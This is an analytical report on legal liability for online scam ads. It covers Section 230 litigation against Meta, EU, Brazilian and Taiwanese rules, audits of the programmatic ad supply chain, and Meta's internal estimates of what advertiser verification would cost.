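The law professor Eric Goldman sides with Meta in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. He argues that a judge who decides which actions are appropriate is second-guessing the editorial decisions that Section 230 was meant to protect. Facebook had removed the seller who cheated Calise, but the seller came back under another name. Goldman also points out that some scams will always get through a self-service ad system, so a ruling for the users could make platforms liable for all of them.

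Judges in the same district disagree about the wording of Meta's terms. Seeborg found nothing in them that obliged Meta to do anything specific about fraudulent ads. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026) reported that the question was open enough for the district court to let Meta appeal before trial. The Ninth Circuit's answer will matter a good deal for this case and perhaps less for the next one, because Meta can rewrite its terms. Users might then end up with more cautious promises. A contract claim also doesn't help the teacher, who has no contract with any of the companies that handled her ad. Such claims could also recreate the problem of 1995, when a company that said it moderated was worse off than one that said nothing.

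Section 230 immunity can bar breach-of-contract claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling its account.

Other plaintiffs say that Meta misled the public about its efforts against harmful ads. In April 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group, sued on behalf of Facebook users in Washington, D.C., under a local consumer protection law. The suit draws on a Reuters report that Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, to come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. According to the same report, Meta charged more for ads when its system flagged the advertiser as a probable scammer.

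In its *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Meta asked the judge to dismiss the suit over scam ads. It argued first that Facebook users agreed to bring any dispute in California, so a consumer group can't sue for them in Washington. It added that Section 230 protects its decisions about which ads to remove, however the plaintiff labels the claim. It also said it had never suggested that its checks were foolproof, and quoted its published statement that "our enforcement isn't perfect".

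The argument about California would be harder to use against a public official, who is not suing as a Facebook user. The consumer affairs commissioner of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, in a case that Tech Justice Law cites in its brief. Santa Clara County has also sued Meta on behalf of the people of California. In *People of the State of California v. Meta*, the county's lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, accuse the company of assuring users and advertisers that it was fighting fraud while it helped scam ads spread.

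A procedural ruling may help all these plaintiffs. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform cannot immediately appeal a lower court's denial of Section 230 immunity. Unless the lower court permits an appeal, as it did in Calise's case, the platform has to go on to the next stage, in which plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

### When the platform's own software writes the ad

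Section 230 doesn't cover material that the platform helped to create. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a woman suing over fraudulent ads for mobile phone subscriptions pointed out that Google's keyword tool suggested "free ringtone" to advertisers who typed "ringtone". A federal judge in California considered the tool neutral and dismissed the case. That tool suggested a word or two, but Meta now offers advertisers software that generates whole ads.

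Investors say they lost more than $300 million in January 2025 on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the scheme. Ads on Facebook and Instagram showed Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, apparently endorsing an investment community that promised returns of 30% to 40% a day. People who clicked joined WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy the stock. Its price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days, while the organisers were selling 240 million shares they had acquired in secret. When this became known, the price fell to 15 cents.

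The investors, led by Joshua Bouck, argued that Meta had helped write the ads. Its Advantage+ Creative tool takes an advertiser's message and produces new text and images based on it. There were at least 86 versions of the ads featuring Subramanian, according to the extracts from Seeborg's order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Seeborg, who dismissed Suddeth's complaint on the same day in March 2026, declined to dismiss this one under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false wording without the scammers' instructions, but held that the wording was still Meta's creation.

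Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that Judge Seeborg was wrong. They would treat a generative tool as neutral, like the older tools, because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether the purpose is lawful or not. Their argument is strongest when the software only rearranges what the scammer supplied. If the scammer uploads a fake endorsement and the tool changes the background colour, Meta has added nothing to the deception. The argument is much weaker if the tool generates a false quotation or rate of return. Seeborg didn't have to decide which had happened, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true.

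The judge also had to consider what Meta knew, because the investors accused it of aiding the fraud. He thought even a cursory look at the ads would have aroused suspicion. Meta replied that software had reviewed them, but he did not accept that as an excuse. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that the ruling skips the hard question of when a company "knows" what its software has scanned. The answer matters for any rule that makes liability depend on knowledge. If an automated scan counts as knowledge, almost every platform knows about every ad, but if it doesn't, a company can avoid knowledge by automating its reviews.

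Bouck's victory lasted less than three months. In June, Meta argued that the suit was really a securities fraud case because it accused Meta of helping to write false statements that led people to buy shares. A 1998 statute bars large class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the suit, but left the investors free to try again in another form. A colleague dismissed two similar suits in July. Goldman doubts that the plaintiffs could succeed under federal securities law either.

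That obstacle is specific to schemes involving listed shares and would not usually arise with a fake shop or a cryptocurrency scam. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness, and American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that the two sides are exchanging evidence. His case could be the first to establish what the ad tools contributed. Goldman also thinks the March ruling suggests that Section 230 offers generative AI little protection in general, because a model that writes something new is not passing on someone else's words. On that reading, the developer of the credit union's chat assistant could not rely on Section 230 either.

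### Europe's conditional exemption

A company loses Europe's hosting exemption if it learns that material it stores is illegal and does not remove it quickly. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the exemption to advertising in *Google France* (2010), after Louis Vuitton complained that searches for its name brought up ads for imitations. The court held that a search engine can use the exemption if its role is neutral, meaning that it neither knows nor controls what advertisers store with it. A search engine can charge for ads and stay neutral, but it may lose its neutrality if it helps to write them or choose the keywords. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court held that a marketplace loses its neutrality if it helps sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promotes those offers.

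By this standard, Meta's position looks weaker in Europe than in California. A court that took *L'Oréal* literally could find that software plays an active role by optimising ads, even if it writes none of the text.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the exemption and still forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. It requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. This test would be awkward to apply to the teacher's ad. The television presenter could say at once that she never endorsed the scheme, but a stranger reporting a suspicious investment offer might not be able to show that it was a fraud.

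In December 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that a site cannot use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under data protection law, even if it is neutral. Someone had posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed the ad within an hour of hearing from her, which would have satisfied a notice-based rule, but copies had already spread. The court held that the site shared responsibility under data protection law for the personal information in its ads. Before publishing ads, the site had to identify those containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent.

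*Russmedia* is the closest Europe has come to requiring checks on ads before publication as a matter of liability. It is unclear how far it extends to scams, because an ordinary photograph of a presenter is personal data but not automatically sensitive data, and the teacher's data does not appear in the ad.

A German court ruled against Meta on September 16, 2026. The operator of a financial website and its founder had sued because scammers used their brand and his image in investment ads. The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026) reports that they sent Meta almost 260 reports in August 2024 and that Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the material. Under the ordinary notice rule, a delay that long could end a platform's exemption from liability. The court also held that Meta could not rely on the Digital Services Act because it exercised continuing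 direction and control over the platform. It ordered Meta to pay damages and to disclose details of the ads and the revenue from them. Meta said it had removed the content reported to it and disagreed with the decision, which is open to appeal. If higher courts uphold the point about control, a platform could be liable for scam ads that nobody had reported.

The successful plaintiffs in these European cases were people or businesses that an ad had misrepresented. Forrest was also misrepresented, and his suit has got further than Bouck's. Someone whose face appears in an ad can prove that it is false, can report it and often has a legal right in her name or image, but someone who lost money has to show why a company she never paid owed her anything. The television presenter may have a better claim than the teacher, even though the teacher lost her savings.

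### Fines for weak safeguards

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A platform can be exempt from liability for each ad and still break this duty, because the duty concerns its safeguards as a whole.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta from an investigation that began in April 2024 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that millions of scam ads had been displayed billions of times in the EU. In its view, Meta had not properly studied tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos or images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment, and the risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. It also said that Meta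 had failed to detect fake accounts created to post scam ads in bulk and had given users poor tools for reporting them.

The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers, train human reviewers and exchange warnings with banks, among other remedies. Meta can now inspect the file and reply, and the findings may change. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If that pace held for a year, the maximum fine would be about $14 billion, slightly less than the $16 billion that Meta reportedly expected from prohibited ads worldwide in 2024. Only part of that income comes from Europe, so a fine near the maximum would probably exceed what Meta earns from such ads in the EU in a year.

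None of that money would go to victims, but the Digital Services Act lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties. A final decision could help them prove the breach, but they would still have to show that better safeguards would have stopped the ad that deceived them.

### Brazil's presumption against platforms that sell ads

Until June 2025, Brazilian law generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. That month, the Supreme Federal Court held this rule partly unconstitutional. Courts must now presume that a platform is liable for illegal content in ads and in posts that someone has paid to promote, even if nobody notified the platform. The platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to take the content down.

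In practice this is fault liability in which the platform has to prove that it took care. That could make a considerable difference, because the platform has the records of its checks and the victim does not. Treating paid and unpaid posts differently also makes sense, because a platform that sells an ad has accepted a customer and usually reviewed the content before anyone sees it. Depending on how strictly Brazilian judges interpret "diligently", the rule could end up close to notice-based liability or close to strict liability.

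### Who is responsible now

None of these decisions measured whether fraud fell. Most of the American decisions concern whether a case may proceed, so the allegation that nearly 30% of ads from China broke Meta's policies remains untested. The European Commission counted ads and views but did not estimate losses. A court order that protects one person's face may lead scammers to use another's, and the courts would have no way of knowing. The decisions have also come slowly. Calise sued in 2021, and the parties are still disputing whether Meta promised him anything.

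| Actor | Usual legal position | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Liable for its own deception | None in law, but victims often cannot find it or recover money from it |
| Affiliate network | Liable in the US if it knew of the deception and took part in it or could control it | A network that did not know |
| Exchange, buying platform or selling platform | Hardly any rulings on scam ads; Section 230 would probably protect it in the US | Helping to create the ad |
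| Publisher in the US | For print ads, liable only if it knew or had reason to know; for online ads, immune | Ads that it helped to create |
| Closed platform in the US | Immune for other people's ads, even if it targeted them | Enforceable promises to users and ads written by its own software, both still in dispute |
| Closed platform in the EU | Exempt until it knows of the illegal ad, then must remove it quickly | An active role in the ad, or duties under data protection law; regulators can also fine it for weak safeguards |
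| Platform selling ads in Brazil | Presumed liable for illegal paid content | Proof that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |

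## What audits of the ad market have found

Courts have barely examined the open ad market, but researchers and trade bodies have studied it from outside for years, mostly to help advertisers, who often can't tell where their money went. Their audits describe how the chain fits together and where information goes missing, but they barely cover scam ads.

### Where the advertisers' money goes

The most ambitious attempt to trace ad spending is ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020). ISBA, which represents British advertisers, commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to trace ads from 15 large companies, including Tesco, Unilever and HSBC, to 12 publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph. The advertisers' contributions covered only a small fraction of the study's cost. The study covered the reputable end of the market, and PwC expected the rest to look worse.

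PwC's records from January to March 2020 showed 267 million ads from these advertisers on these publishers' sites. For each ad, PwC tried to match the buying platform's entry with the selling platform's. It could match only 31 million, or 12%, because the rest of the data was too poor. Firms recorded dates, currencies and revenue in different ways, and some kept only totals. As many as four firms had to approve the release of a single set of data about one part of a chain. Problems with data access and formats delayed the study by nine months.

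Publishers received 51% of the money spent on the matched ads, and agencies and technology firms took 34%. PwC couldn't explain the remaining 15%, which was the difference between the winning bids in the buying platforms' records and the revenue in the selling platforms' records. Possible causes include hidden fees, resale between intermediaries, currency conversion and errors in the data. The unexplained share ranged from 0% to 86% on individual routes.

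The low match rate matters for liability because a fault rule depends on someone working out afterwards what each firm did. An investigator with a court order and a single ad to trace would have an easier job than PwC. But PwC was working for large companies that were entitled to much of the data, and even they waited more than a year for it. The retired teacher would start with a screenshot at most.

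The US Association of National Advertisers (ANA) now publishes a similar audit every quarter, with a different measure. It deducts fees, then the cost of ads that nobody could measure, that never appeared on a visible part of the screen, that were shown to bots, or that ran on sites built only to carry ads. In the first study, published in 2023 and covering 21 advertisers and $123 million of spending, the ANA reported that 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform was left after these deductions. The latest figure, for the second quarter of 2026, is a record 45.1 cents, according to the *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) by Fiducia, a technology company. Fiducia helps the ANA produce the figures, so the industry is assessing itself.

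The improvement has not been steady. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which covers the first quarter, put the share at 36.3% at the end of 2025 and 43.3% three months later. Over the same period, the number of companies supplying data rose from 35 to 66, so some of the rebound may come from a different mix of advertisers. All of them volunteered, and they probably watch their spending more closely than most advertisers do.

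The ANA also compared the top-performing half of its advertisers with the rest. In the first quarter, 54.0% of the top half's spending reached ads that passed every test, compared with 32.1% for the bottom half. Some gap was inevitable because the ANA sorted the advertisers by this measure. Fees explain little of the gap. The bottom half advertised on about 67,000 sites and apps, twice as many as the top half, and spent 21.4% of its money on ads that nobody could measure. Advertisers can apparently avoid much waste by being more selective about where they buy. But they can't easily be more selective about exchanges, because these reports give only market averages, with no equivalent of the published fraud rankings of British banks.

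### How the registries are supposed to work

*Before & After* (2024), a paper on the EU's disinformation code, explains that until 2017 a fraudster could sell ad space on a website it did not control. A buying platform that received a request to bid for space on a famous newspaper's site had no simple way to check that the newspaper was involved. The trade body IAB responded with three linked records.

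A publisher posts a file called ads.txt on its website. Each line names an exchange or selling platform, gives an account number there, and shows whether the account belongs to the publisher or a reseller. A line can also include a certification number for the platform. The teacher's local newspaper might list account 4417 at one selling platform as its own and account 902 at another as a reseller's.

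Each exchange or selling platform publishes a matching file, called sellers.json, that lists the accounts it pays. The file gives each account holder's name and web address and classifies the holder as a publisher, an intermediary or both. A platform may mark a holder's identity as confidential.

The supply-chain record is sent with the request for bids and lists, in order, every firm that has handled the ad space. A careful buying platform starts with the last seller on the list and checks that firm's sellers.json file for an account belonging to the firm before it. It repeats this check back to the publisher, then checks the publisher's ads.txt file to see whether the publisher authorised the sale. If a link is missing, the platform can refuse to bid.

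### How errors and shared accounts weaken them

Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, 2022) tested how far this checking could work in practice. They collected the files in February 2022 and compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. The table gives the rates of four kinds of error in ads.txt files.

| Error | Comparison sites | Misinformation sites |
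|---|---|---|
| The publisher lists an account as its own, but the exchange lists it as an intermediary's | 51% | 64% |
| The publisher lists an account as a reseller's, but the exchange lists it as a publisher's | 47% | 65% |
| The exchange has no record of the account number | 65% | 83% |
| The publisher claims the same relationship through several accounts, but the exchange lists only one | 33% | 49% |

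Misinformation sites do worse on every measure, but the middle column is the bigger problem for enforcement. Many honest sites also have faulty files, so an error is weak evidence of fraud. A buying platform that refused every site with a faulty file would lose a large amount of legitimate ad space.

Missing information makes checking even harder. Fewer than a quarter of the bid requests the researchers examined included a supply-chain record. Exchanges that served at least one of the misinformation sites in the study had marked 46% of their sellers as confidential, compared with 0.1% at exchanges that served none. A few very large companies may account for much of this difference, since Google marks many sellers as confidential and deals with almost everyone.

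The most serious weakness involves ads.txt files that contain no errors. An exchange normally gives a company one account number, which it can use for all its websites. Suppose the local newspaper's owner uses its number for the newspaper and a sister site about football, then agrees to share it with an unrelated site that publishes invented health cures, in return for a cut of the income. The health site adds the number to its ads.txt file. When a buying platform checks the file, it finds a real account at a real exchange, and the health site looks like another of the newspaper's sister sites. The industry calls this "dark pooling".

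An exchange pays the account holder, so a site that copies someone else's account number earns nothing directly from doing so. To get paid, the site needs the cooperation of the account holder or of an intermediary that puts many clients through one account. Copying can still help a bad site look well connected when it applies to join other exchanges.

Vekaria and colleagues found 79,000 account numbers that more than one website used, with an average of 70 sites in each group sharing a number. Some of this sharing is legitimate. About 8,700 of the groups included at least one misinformation site, and 85% of those groups had sites with different owners, compared with 41% of the other groups. Because a site can write anything in its own file, the researchers also loaded 669 misinformation sites in a browser and looked for shared account numbers in the advertising traffic. They saw 297 in use,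 issued by 38 exchanges, including 120 issued by Google.

Some of this sharing takes place within official programmes. Google lets partner firms manage advertising for many small publishers through one account, and the researchers linked these partners to 27 misinformation sites that broke Google's rules for publishers. They could not tell from the public documents whether Google or the partner was supposed to vet the sites. This kind of delegation makes it hard to say who was careless, even where one company designed the arrangement. Provenance records for AI models would likewise depend on each firm declaring its suppliers accurately.

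### Whether faked sites declined

There is surprisingly little evidence that the registries reduced the number of faked sites. They did make the crudest form of this fraud detectable, because buyers can now check whether the newspaper authorised the account. Some buyers seem to do so, since among the misinformation sites that Vekaria and colleagues studied, those with an ads.txt file attracted ads from twice as many brands, on average, as those without. But sites that post a file are probably also larger and better run, which would attract advertisers anyway.

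Fraud may also have moved into shared accounts. More than half the misinformation sites that shared an account with unrelated sites carried ads from well-known brands, compared with less than a third of those that did not. This too is a correlation, though one would expect it if a ban on faked addresses had pushed bad sites towards borrowed accounts. Nobody appears to have counted faked sites before and after 2017 and compared exchanges that adopted the files early with those that adopted them late.

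Audits observe the market under one set of rules, so they can reveal a gap but not what would happen if somebody had to pay for it. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2024) went further with an experiment. The researchers identified 1,700 popular publishers, 644 exchanges and selling platforms, and 635 advertisers linked to problem sites through shared accounts. They sent warnings to a random two-thirds and kept the rest as a comparison group. They emailed publishers first, then exchanges and selling platforms, then advertisers, so that they could tell whose action had solved a problem.

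The experiment compared each warned firm with a similar unwarned one, and counted a success if the warned firm's problems fell relative to its partner's. By this measure, 81.6% of the exchanges and selling platforms improved, as did 72.6% of the advertisers and 54% of the publishers. The publishers' result is close to what chance would produce. The averages are less encouraging. Relative to the comparison group, exchanges and selling platforms ended up with 0.7 fewer shared accounts each, but the advertisers' figure rose by 0.7 and the number of problem sites using a publisher's accounts rose by 2.9. A few firms whose problems grew sharply could explain why the averages look worse than the success rates, but the experiment hardly proves that warnings clean up the market.

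The ranking still makes sense, because an exchange issues the account numbers and can withdraw them, whereas a publisher can't delete its number from a stranger's file. One small publisher admitted, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add." An ad network insisted that the researchers' report was wrong, but within hours it had noted in its own sellers.json file that it no longer worked with the misinformation site, so it evidently could have acted earlier. The exchanges and selling platforms look like the cheapest avoiders of this harm. But they earn a share of every sale and so lose money by removing a site, and the researchers' emails informed them without changing that incentive.

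### Ads on harmful pages

Misinformation sites depend largely on advertising, and much of the money comes from companies that would rather not fund them. The main study is *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024), published in Nature. An earlier version, *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024), combined lists of misinformation sites with commercial data on where ads ran from 2019 to 2021. Advertising supported 74% of the sites, and 55% of the most active advertisers had ads on at least some of them.

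The share of advertisers found on misinformation sites depends on which advertisers are counted. NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024) reports that the research covered nine million ads from 42,000 advertisers and that between 46% and 80% of brands in the top industries regularly advertised on such sites. NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells ratings of news sites, and the researchers used those ratings to decide which sites counted as misinformation.

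Most of the company decision-makers whom Ahmad and colleagues questioned did not know that their ads appeared on misinformation sites, and they strongly preferred to avoid it. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that advertisers learn a lot about who sees their ads but little about the websites that show them. Vekaria and colleagues got similar answers when they wrote to 55 well-known brands whose ads they had found on misinformation sites. Eleven replied, and eight said they had not known about or intended the placements. Four were already using a service meant to prevent them.

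Ads also reach, or at least support, sites that break the law. For their experiment with warnings, Vekaria and colleagues started from existing lists of problem sites and kept those that still worked and requested ads. These included 309 sites from lists of phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, as well as 136 piracy sites and six sites under sanctions. A request doesn't prove that an ad was shown, but the researchers recorded ads from 635 advertisers on the problem sites that used shared accounts.

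The consultancy Adalytics looked for the most embarrassing ad placements it could find. Its *“AI” brand safety technology* documents ads for brands such as Walmart and Prudential on pages with titles like "Decapitation" and "Child pornography". These titles don't show that the pages are illegal, since an encyclopaedia might use either. But the examples cast doubt on the protection that advertisers thought they had bought, because many of the ads carried code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, two firms that check placements for advertisers. DoubleVerify and Fandom, a large publisher featured in the report, told the trade publication AdExchanger that the vast majority of campaigns on Fandom had no such placements. They may well be right, because Adalytics showed that these placements happen but did not measure how often.

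### Ads shown to robots

Estimates of ad fraud vary widely. Fiducia estimates that 0.1% of ad spending went to robots in the second quarter of 2026, while Vekaria and colleagues cite a research firm's estimate that advertisers lose nearly a quarter of their spending to ad fraud of all kinds. These figures cover different markets and types of fraud, but the gap also reflects who detects the fraud. The ANA's audit compares buying platforms' records with those of verification firms such as DoubleVerify, so it counts any robot those firms miss as a person.

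In a report published in March 2025, Adalytics tested how well the industry detects robots by analysing the source code of millions of ads that robots had received between 2019 and 2025. Many of these robots announced themselves as robots or worked from known data centres. Google, The Trade Desk (a large buying platform) and other companies had said publicly that they used a specialist firm to screen out robots before bidding, yet Adalytics found that even Google's and The Trade Desk's own ads had gone to robots. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that in some cases a verification firm had correctly identified the visitor as a robot and the ad ran anyway.

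DoubleVerify's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) had already accused Adalytics of manipulating data to promote its own services. DoubleVerify's main reply, according to Adgully's *DoubleVerify slams Adalytics report, Calls claims "Inaccurate" on GIVT billing* (2025), was that advertisers don't pay for these views. Both sides could be right, because a robot can receive an ad that the seller later removes from the bill. Adalytics could see the ad but not the invoice, and AdExchanger reported that it was unclear whether advertisers had paid.

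DoubleVerify's own figures for 2026 show that fraud on desktop computers in North America fell 48% in a year, to 0.9%. According to PPC Land, the company's laboratory also found that AI bots produced 15% of clicks in unprotected campaigns, although not all of those bots were fraudulent. DoubleVerify sells the protection and ran the laboratory study while testing a new product.

### Who pays when an ad is wasted

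Trade contracts cover ads shown to robots. Advertisers usually pay per thousand views, so their bills depend on which views count. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, sets guidelines for identifying and removing robot views. Another, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), certifies companies that meet its standards. DoubleVerify defended its conduct by citing both sets of standards, according to MediaNews4U (2025). If a firm in the chain removes a robot's view before billing, the advertiser doesn't pay for it, and the publisher may earn nothing from it.

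If an ad is later found to have been shown to a robot, the advertiser has to ask for a refund or for free replacement ads, known in the trade as "make-goods". By then the selling platform may have paid the publisher, and their contract decides which of them bears the loss. The sequential liability clauses that DMG Media complained about similarly shift the loss from unpaid bills to a publisher that did not choose the buyer. ISBA found that contract terms across its study were inconsistent and that firms interpreted them inconsistently.

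Three people on the buying side told AdExchanger that advertisers pay verification firms a share of each ad's price, whether or not the seller compensates the advertiser for views by bots. A firm paid this way loses customers if its reputation gets bad enough, but it doesn't bear the loss when a particular check fails.

The industry considers the system a success. TAG (2025) reported that advertisers had reclaimed $13.6 billion in value through improvements in efficiency, quality and transparency, and credited its own partnership with the ANA and Fiducia. TAG certifies the companies in the market and also helps run the audit that produced this figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures only the value recovered for advertisers.

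The teacher is not a party to any of these contracts, and the ad used to cheat her would not trigger a refund. It would pass the ANA's tests of whether an advertiser's money was well spent, because it was visible on a real person's screen and the newspaper was genuine. If a bot had opened the page instead, the criminal might have been entitled to a partial refund.

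## What happened when platforms had to verify advertisers

Audits record what firms in the ad market did. Internal Meta documents also record what its staff thought it would cost to act differently. Reuters obtained these documents, which cover about four years, and reported on them in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes republished two of the articles after honouring the series, and the insurance magazine Carrier Management reprinted a third, about advertiser verification (checking who advertisers are before their ads may run). Reuters chose which documents to describe, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said they "present a selective view". But the people who wrote them were planning budgets and had little reason to make their employer look bad.

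### What enforcement would have cost Meta

Meta's software estimates the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate was 95% or more. A likely scammer below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction. The 95% threshold is far above the one of about 5% in the earlier invented example, although banning a customer is harsher than refusing one ad. Even so, if Meta's estimates were accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers it rated at 90% were committing fraud, and Meta kept selling them ads.

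Stone defended the higher prices as a way to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in the months after Meta introduced them, tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. The policy probably deterred some scammers. But Hua and Spier's model implies that higher prices may drive out honest advertisers whom the software wrongly flags before they drive out successful scammers. Meta also kept the extra money, which liability would send to the victims.

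In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Income lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward that limit. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The team could therefore have removed less than 4% of that income before reaching its limit. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had written, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

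Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, less than it earned in two months from the riskiest ones. The staff who made this comparison in November 2024 also wrote that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy. He called the estimate that 10% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. Meta planned a smaller reduction in the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

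Verifying every advertiser would have cost about $2 billion, according to the documents, and Meta could have lost up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those that remained unverified. That would be about $7.9 billion of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Some of the lost revenue would have come from criminals, which is no loss to society, and some from honest advertisers who did not complete the check. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. He also said that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue, up from the 55% that the documents gave for 2024. One supplier had quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which staff considered too expensive, but Stone said Meta turned the supplier down because its process was too slow.

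The staff also estimated that rules making Meta liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, which is on about the same scale as the cost of verifying all advertisers worldwide. The fines Meta expected were far smaller. These figures may cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. The estimate is the best available evidence that liability could change a large platform's decision, although it is a forecast about rules that did not exist.

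Meta's experience in China shows how much the company could achieve without universal verification. Chinese companies, which may advertise to people abroad, spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. About 19% of that money came from ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and again allowed new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. One document linked the pause to a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China.

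### Taiwan's law

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for and received more time but still did not satisfy the regulators. Police figures help explain their impatience. In July 2024, 97.9% of fake-investment victims had first seen the scam in a Meta ad and 2.1% in a Google ad, according to 警政署's *劉世芳：內政部公布打詐儀錶板 提升全民防詐意識* (2024), a notice from the national police.

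That month, the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. The law firm Winkler Partners explains the duties in its guide, *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Since January 1, 2025, a platform has had to verify both the advertiser and whoever is paying for the ad, using stricter methods for riskier customers. The methods include digital signatures, one-time passwords and comparing bank account details. The platform must also name the advertiser and the funder, label the ad as an ad, and disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. When the police or a regulator reports a suspected scam, or the platform learns of one itself, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block the ad. It must also suspend the account and give the police the advertiser's details.

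A platform that fails to deal with a suspected scam in this way becomes jointly liable, with the advertiser and the funder, for the losses of people who believed the ad. A victim can then collect the whole sum from the platform, leaving the platform to pursue the criminal. This is notice-based liability with a deadline, so someone who sent money before the platform knew about the ad would have no claim under this provision. The penalty for failing to verify advertisers is a fine.

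The Act also protects platforms from claims by people they harm while complying, such as an honest seller whose account they suspend. This makes it safe for a platform to act quickly, but a mistake then costs the platform only the revenue it loses. According to the theory of over-cautious platforms, lawmakers should watch that cost.

The Act applies only to large platforms at the end of the chain, where the public sees the ad. The government's first list named Google, Meta, TikTok and LINE, the messaging app. These platforms must make sure an ad carries the required information even if it came through an ad network. Exchanges and buying platforms have no comparable duty as advertising platforms, even though a buying platform holds the criminal's account. This distinction hardly matters for a closed platform such as Meta, which both sells the ads and shows them. The ad used to cheat the retired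 teacher would probably fall outside the Act, since a small local newspaper is unlikely to meet the size threshold.

### Why small fines followed a large threat

Regulators in Taiwan told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran, according to documents described in Carrier Management. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines. It had been earning about $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its own rules, about 18% of its ad business there.

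Taiwan's fines were small. In May 2025, the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $34,000) for two ads that did not name the advertiser and funder. TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025) reported on July 1 that the ministry had added NT$15 million for 23 similar cases. The ministry put the total for 2025 at about $590,000, less than 0.2% of what Meta used to earn from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan. In August 2026, it imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each, one for failing to disclose AI-generated images of people and the other for the handling of scam ads.

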